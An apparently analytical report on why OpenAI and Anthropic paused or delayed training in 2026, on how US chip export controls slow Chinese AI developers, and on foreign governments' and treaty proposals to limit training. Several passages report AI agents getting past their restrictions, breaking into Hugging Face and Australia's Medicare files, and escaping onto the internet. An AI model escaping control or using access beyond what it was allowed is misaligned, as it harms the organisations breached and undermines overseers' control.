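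The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, as Tech Trenches points out, and some research makes a model both safer and more capable.

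### Why they paused

The agents' break-ins are the clearest cause. OpenAI stopped training in September because an agent had got past its restrictions, and Anthropic linked its summer halt to similar incidents. OpenAI's explanations of its August pause were less consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that at a briefing the same day, OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, said everything it was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". Astra and the Hugging Face attack probably both contributed to the pause, since Astra alone was enough to require one under OpenAI's rules, and the attack had shown how badly the company's research systems needed repair.

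Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the November delay. That seems plausible, since the delay concerned the theft of weights and came months after the break-ins. But the break-ins may have influenced it indirectly. Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack when calling for a slowdown in September, and the delay came from a decision to hold the next model to a higher standard.

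The companies' own safety rules also had some effect. OpenAI could have weakened its Preparedness Framework, as Anthropic had weakened its policy in February, but it paused instead. In September Altman said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. This practice helps explain why so much work stopped after one agent's questions to a chatbot disproved an assumption that the safety case relied on.

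Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter of 28 July. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?" But OpenAI says it restricted its models immediately after the attack, which it had disclosed a week before the letter. Staff pressure may have mattered more later. At a staff meeting in September, after several warnings and resignations, Altman discussed possibly pausing jointly with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

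Legal liability gave the companies another reason to stop. A developer that knew its agents could escape and carried on unchanged would struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei says he wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they comply with AI regulations. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, but most of the large lawsuits came after the break-ins and the first pauses. Fear of future suits may have contributed to the pauses, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

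Expected regulation is similarly hard to assess. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in early August. The government had also taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose when to resume, so it might reasonably prefer pausing to waiting for an order. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it planned to delay Astra's release, which at least suggests it was thinking about how officials would react.

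Sceptics suspect that the companies wanted to look responsible before selling shares to the public, which fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety, as Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, which may explain some of the rise, and the prospectus had listed the delay as a risk to the business, not as a selling point.

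None of these causes explains why the companies thought they could risk a pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder for Chinese developers to copy their models through distillation. The Chinese developers then fell further behind, which made slowing down less risky. This helps explain the timing, but it barely addresses the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which remained close.

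### How much progress six weeks represents

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Two long-running measures of AI capability roughly show how much the field advances in six weeks.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. During a delay of length *d*, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, or 0.38 of a doubling, and 2^0.38 is about 1.3, so a horizon of 20 hours would grow to about 26.

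The same six-week delay would have mattered less in the past. METR's doubling time in March 2025 was seven months, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, and at that rate the horizon grows only about 15% in six weeks. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

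The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and the best score on it has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, it rises about 1.6 points in six weeks. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, beat the previous record by five points.

These figures measure how much the frontier gains in an average six weeks. They don't measure how late Anthropic's next model will be, because pretraining is only one step in making it. In the meantime, Anthropic can use its chips for reinforcement learning on existing models. Its researchers can keep testing methods at small scale and improving the data, so that the run gets better results when it starts. Anthropic may also have more chips by then. Suppose the run would have taken 12 weeks in November, but Anthropic can use 20% more chips in January. If speed rises in proportion to the number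 of chips, the run takes 10 weeks, and Anthropic recovers two of the six weeks it lost.

In Lifland's model, the late start delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. It could be a larger one if the staff transfers also slow the research, or if Anthropic extends the delay in January.

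OpenAI's pauses were shorter but may have slowed the company more per day, because they stopped reinforcement learning, part of the later work that had long driven most of its progress. The pauses lasted two weeks in summer and 11 days in September, 25 days in total. At the current rate, METR's time horizon grows about 17% in that time. Some work continued during both pauses, so OpenAI probably lost less progress than that.

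### What rivals did in the meantime

There is no firm evidence that Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI division followed OpenAI and Anthropic in pausing training. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept competing with each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's second pause, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during its own pretraining delay. A Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* questioned how the companies' calls for a slowdown fit with their steady release of advanced models. Companies can release models they trained earlier, so a training pause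 might not affect their products until months later.

The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic probably overlapped, but each company was responding to its own incidents. OpenAI later said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). In the two-company example, a company should slow down only if it thinks its rival probably will too. OpenAI paused without knowing whether its rivals would, most likely because it had its own reason to stop. A company whose agents are escaping onto the internet benefits from repairing its systems whatever its rivals do. Once it has made the repairs, it no longer has that reason to pause, but it still faces pressure to keep up with Google and the others.

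## American chip controls on China

Chinese developers have had much less choice about when to train than OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose when to stop and when to resume. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the best AI chips out of China, the clearest attempt by any state to slow another's training. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to 14 months. The controls probably account for only a few months of that lag, because Chinese developers also have less money and have found several ways around the rules.

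### Why chips are easy to control

Export controls work best on goods that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips and depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019. With older machines, China can make decent chips but not the best ones.

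AI chips also need very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and China can't make enough of it. The United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

A ban on finished chips hurts Chinese developers within months, while the limits on chipmaking machines and memory determine how quickly China can build replacements.

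### From the H100 to rented chips

The first rules, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's best chips, including the H100. Nvidia got around the rules by selling China slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, which helped DeepSeek's rise. Washington banned those too a year after the first rules. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim lists other failures in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. The dies had as much total computing power as about a million H100s. News of the ban on memory chips leaked five months early, so Chinese companies stockpiled enough for several years.

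In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue, as Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would not restart shipments of essential materials until the sales resumed.

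In December 2025 Trump went further and announced sales of the H200 to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Under a rule issued in January, officials judge each licence application separately instead of presuming they will refuse it, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The US government takes a 25% cut, and China can receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sells in the United States. Beijing at first told its companies not to buy, but relented in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026).

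The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers rented chips. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if the centre gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide, a limit far too low for frontier pretraining. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large run among small sites. The limit also applies to chips already installed if the data centre later rents them to Chinese companies.

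The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Chip factories also need a licence to ship advanced chips for a designer that the US government hasn't approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That requirement should make it harder to repeat what Huawei did at TSMC.

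### Signs of a shortage

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 comparison by Epoch AI reported in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch used satellite images of Horinger's cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the site could use. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 early in 2028.

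Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Huawei's for the same electricity. If Colossus 2 used only the Nvidia chips, its 14-fold advantage would also require between five and six times as much power. China has plenty of electricity for a site of that size, but Huawei would struggle to supply enough chips to fill it.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, acknowledged in September that "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China," according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The chip Huawei plans for 2029 would have about 40% of the training speed of one that Nvidia was due to release in late 2026. Black-market prices also suggest a shortage. Racks of Nvidia's B300 chips were selling in China for as much as $2.8 million by November, Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas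 cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

The evidence of delayed models comes mostly from unnamed people close to the companies. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. It now expects the next one to take a year or more if it loses access to all the chips it rents abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay the model into 2027.

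The rule can't have caused much of Z.ai's delay so far, since it took effect in the month the model was due. One of the newspaper's sources partly blamed the delay on better American defences against distillation. The delays that the sources attribute to the rule are still forecasts.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. Because there are no records of successful smuggling, Epoch AI gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand. American officials say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. DeepSeek did not name the chips it used in its V4 report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

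Until November, renting servers abroad was easier and legal, so the controls moved some Chinese training overseas but did not stop it. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model.

Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what it can use for the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s. Rented chips account for more of the computing power usable for these models because they sit in much larger clusters than China's own chips do.

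The November rule has already changed some plans. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and it is looking for computing power in Europe. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. But Lutnick's department has to enforce the rule, and critics accuse him of stalling an earlier crackdown on diverted chips. The rule also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could for now rent chips in Virginia.

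Earlier enforcement had some effect. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

### Distillation and efficient training

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips through distillation, by training their own models on an American model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the American company's chips produce the examples, which leaves the Chinese developer's chips free for other uses. Other Chinese developers can then distil the new model.

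Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, including more than 151 million that it linked to Alibaba. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique and treats the American campaign against it as political.

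American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. Programming ability is especially hard to protect because customers who use a model to write software have to see the code and the steps the model takes, and distillers can test whether the code works. One of The Business Times' sources says Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models.

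Some of the catching up comes from better methods. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 scored 139.3 on a capability index after training with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company released a month later, scored 138.7 with almost 90 times as much compute. The comparison favors DeepSeek because R1 had been specially trained to reason step by step, but it still shows that a developer with far fewer chips can match a rival that uses its chips less efficiently.

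American companies can copy efficient methods once DeepSeek publishes them, and they have more chips for testing their own ideas. Efficiency is therefore a better explanation for one Chinese model doing surprisingly well than for several Chinese developers keeping up for years.

### DeepSeek moves to Huawei

DeepSeek is going furthest in replacing American chips. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Answering users' questions is much easier than training, because a company can spread the work over many small groups of chips. Using Huawei chips for this also frees Nvidia chips for training.

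Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. SemiAnalysis says an earlier attempt delayed one of DeepSeek's models. The software for Chinese chips is also buggy and poorly documented, which is one reason Epoch AI expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. DeepSeek is now trying again with its next flagship, V5, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 matches other Chinese models, it would be the best evidence yet that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia, though Huawei would still have to make enough chips for the other developers.

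### How much of the lag comes from the controls

The size of the lag depends on the measure. Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Stanford's annual AI report said in April 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model was only 2.7% ahead, according to MeriTalk. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

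The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. IFP thinks this gap should put China about 13 months behind, judging by how models have improved with more compute in the past. It estimates that distillation shortens the lag by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the lag Epoch observes.

A sixteenfold gap in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. It is unknown how large the gap would be without the controls. Some gap would remain, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that both the controls and a lack of capital limit Chinese startups' computing power.

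The table applies IFP's figures to three guesses about a world without controls, assuming that distillation always wins back half the lag.

| American advantage in computing power | Lag without distillation | Lag with distillation | Part of today's lag due to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (today) | 13 months | 6.5 months | — |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.6 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |
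| 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | 4.9 months |

Chinese companies' orders give some idea of which row is most realistic. By the end of 2025 they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, at about $27,000 each, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s suitable for advanced training. Two million more would cut the American advantage from 16 times to about ten. Without controls, China could also have bought newer chips, and Huawei could have used TSMC's factories for years, so an American advantage of four to eight times seems plausible. The controls would then account for roughly two to three months of the present lag. Without distillation, their effect would be twice as large.

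If the new rule took away every chip China rents, the same arithmetic suggests that the American advantage would grow from 16 times to 24, and the lag would grow by about two months before accounting for distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule adds six months to the American lead in computing power, which need not mean six more months of lead in models. A company like Moonshot, which rents most of its chips abroad, would lose far more than the average.

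Looking only at flagship models also understates the controls' effect. A company short of chips can still put most of those it has into one important training run. Heim compares it to a factory with few production lines, which can make a single good product but can't make many or serve a large market. Chinese developers may therefore stay close on benchmarks while running fewer experiments and serving fewer customers.

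#### How one could tell

Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier lag for comparison. The months after November 2026 offer a better test, because the new rule affects some Chinese developers much more than others. If Moonshot's next model is six months late and DeepSeek's V5 arrives on time, the loss of rented chips is the most likely reason. If all the Chinese developers are late by about the same amount, the defences against distillation are a better explanation, because they affect all of them. DeepSeek's switch to Huawei complicates the comparison, because the switch itself could delay V5.

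### Do the controls also speed up American training?

Chip controls that slow training in China may directly speed it up in the United States, though only slightly. American companies can't get enough chips, so when Nvidia can't sell one to China, another customer, usually an American one, buys it. The January rule requires exporters of the H200 to certify that American buyers have enough chips.

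The controls also have an indirect effect, through talk of a race with China. On a visit to Washington, several people told Qian that tighter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how big a lead they needed. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, especially because the US could also widen its lead by advancing its own AI through recursive self-improvement.

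Anthropic, by contrast, argues that closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which by Amodei's reasoning would leave more room for pacing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. ChinaTalk similarly argues that a slowdown would shrink the lead less than people assume, because if American companies held back their models for six months, Chinese developers would also lose six months of new models to learn from.

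There is little evidence that the controls themselves create talk of a race. That talk was especially loud in January 2025, when DeepSeek's success convinced many people that the controls had failed. Jensen Huang and David Sacks have both warned that China is close behind, and both have pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Chinese progress seems to cause more alarm in Washington than the controls do. Supporters of the controls could still easily answer Qian's criticism by saying in advance how many months of lead would be enough for them to slow down.

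### A Chinese supply chain

Foreign pressure can also push a country to make what it can no longer buy, as Taiwan's scientists tried to do with plutonium. Huawei has developed its chips faster since 2022, which worried some American officials. They concluded that selling China the H200 might slow its efforts to become self-sufficient in chips while still denying it the newest ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

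Beijing's response didn't support that theory. It kept its companies from buying the H200 for months to protect Chinese chipmakers, and still aimed for self-sufficiency when it relented. The controls may have made that aim more urgent, but lifting some of them didn't end it. Selling more chips would also help Chinese developers immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

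RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) argues that the controls also force Chinese companies to choose between building the best models now and becoming less vulnerable to sanctions later. DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips is an example of the latter. If enough developers do the same, Washington will eventually lose much of its power to slow them.

Huawei probably won't catch up with Nvidia until well after 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is expected to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

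## Foreign governments' demands on American AI companies

The United States can slow Chinese training because Chinese developers need chips that it and its allies control. Other governments have much less to withhold from American developers, which can train at home on Nvidia's chips. In autumn 2026, the European Union questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, Australia promised new safety laws, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these steps limits the size or timing of a training run.

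### What other governments can withhold

A foreign government's main leverage over an American AI company is access to its market. It can fine a company that does business there, block a model's sale, or make the company liable for damage its AI agents cause. A company that loses foreign customers has less money to train its next model. But the company can withhold a new model from that country and keep training at home, so a foreign rule may delay the model's release there without slowing its development.

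A few governments control supplies that AI training needs. The Netherlands could probably restrict training the most, because TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML to make Nvidia's chips. If the Dutch government blocked exports of these machines to Taiwan, American developers would eventually run short of chips. So far it has used this power alongside Washington, against China. The Netherlands relies on American protection through NATO, and Taiwan relies on American support against China, so both would take a large risk by cutting off American companies.

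### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, poses such a risk. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Developers do not need permission to start a training run.

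Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, a large part of the cost of a frontier model.

The Commission's first big test of these powers came from the agents' break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of scientific advisers on 9 October, and that the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety measures and outside evaluations. It also asked whether the agents had affected European companies and how OpenAI and Anthropic had since changed their risk assessments.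 The Commission received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

#### Does the Act cover training and internal tests?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers conclude that the Act cannot apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model got out and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources describe a broader argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

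The official's argument would have little effect on training, because a company could train any model it kept contained. Under the broader argument, the Commission could ask what a company had checked before a run began and fine it for a poor answer. Companies would then have a reason to delay a run until their checks were ready, as OpenAI already does when it writes a safety case. But the broader argument is harder to reconcile with an exemption that explicitly covers testing and development.

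#### Delays to training in Europe

European law has delayed some training, though the clearest case involved privacy law rather than the AI Act. In June 2024, Meta postponed training its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to wait. Meta began that training about a year later. It released several new Llama models in the meantime, so the delay restricted one source of data but did not stop the company's frontier training.

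Competition law could also affect training data. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* reports that the Commission opened an investigation into Google in December 2025, partly over whether it had trained models on YouTube videos without paying their creators or letting them refuse. Google also bars rival developers from training on those videos. A ruling against Google might make its data more expensive but might also give its rivals more to train on.

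American retaliation also constrains the EU. President Trump accuses it of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal investigations of two leading developers would add to that dispute.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In December 2025 Australia dropped plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The government set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no legal powers. It reversed course within a year.

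On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into private statistical files at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI noticed the breach only in August and did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a low-level public inbox (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). The company says the agent did not reach any patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman in person.

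On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for mandatory safety standards, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a regulator that can evaluate models and penalise companies. The government is also considering making it a crime for companies to fail to prevent their models from doing serious harm. The regulator would also oversee safety checks during development, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. That could bring Australian officials closer to training than the Commission has been, but they would check safety measures, not decide how large a training run could be.

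The breach probably sped up this change more than it caused it. Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI is not expected to face consequences, because the agent broke no existing Australian law. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting, which suggests they don't expect it to burden them much.

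Australia has more bargaining power over data and land. It has refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law for model training, so they have to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. Both companies also have partnerships with proposed data centres, among the largest in the country, that await government approval. Officials may now give more weight to whether a company benefits the community. Rejecting the projects would leave the companies with less computing power in future, but Albanese wants the investment.

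### A call from 22 leaders

Albanese was one of 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, who had signed a joint statement on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that United Nations members explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

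The statement is not binding and, as DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, does not call for research to slow. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Dutch prime minister signed, but the statement does not mention withholding supplies.

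Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wants the institution to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check how countries use nuclear material. In Taiwan, international inspectors helped uncover suspicious nuclear work, but American pressure was needed to stop it.

### Washington and Beijing

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",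 but the Chinese announcement still used the term "AI".

The channel needs much more work before it can operate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. A likely example of such an incident is an agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

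Trump ruled out anything more ambitious, saying the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. By Amodei's reasoning, such a lead would leave room for a fairly long slowdown, but Trump took it as a reason to share nothing. He is open to some agreements with China about dangerous technology, however. At the same summit he argued for arms control talks with China and Russia, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

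The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Afterwards, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would not limit how fast either country trains models.

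#### China's warnings about control

Xi said at the White House in September that the United States and China had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). A Chinese standards committee was more specific in its 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

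Despite these warnings, Beijing has not offered to limit training. Its foreign ministry talks about promoting AI's development and improving its governance together. An American sceptic could also argue that China, which has fewer chips, gains from any caution it encourages in the United States. China could make its concern more convincing by using the incident channel to report failures of its own models, or by letting foreigners inspect a data centre.

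### Two proposals for a limit on training

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and set a lower limit for further training of existing models. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit. To check compliance, members would track AI chips, move all but very small clusters into declared sites, and let monitors verify what the chips were used for.

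Finke starts from a similar cap and asks how it should end, assuming China and NATO members sign. Progress would continue under the cap because developers would still find better methods and data. A new organisation would spend a fixed period working out when larger training runs would be safe, and members would then raise the cap in steps.

Under Finke's proposal, a member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, a member could leave before that country caught up.

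The United States would give up more computing power than China under either plan, because its top companies have about 16 times as much as China's and could not use it for larger training runs. China would have to reveal where its chips are, including the smuggled ones. Other countries with large data centres would need to enforce the same cap, or developers could move their training there.

### Nobody to compel the two leaders

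South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under pressure from a country that protected them. The United States and China have no protector, and no other country could punish either of them severely enough to force compliance. Finke accepts this and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even that depends on other countries still having something to trade with them once they have advanced AI. Under some proposals, each member would hold a digital key that the other members' AI data centres need to run, and could shut those centres down by withholding the key. Finke hopes for such a system but does not count on it.

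Liam Patell and Oliver Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper discusses the use of AI, not its training, but two of the difficulties it identifies would also affect a cap on training. A country that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might accept almost any penalty for breaking its word. A later government might also have different aims from the one that made the promise.

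They also warn that a rival might attack first if it feared such dominance, though researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. The threat of an attack would pressure the leading country, but carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

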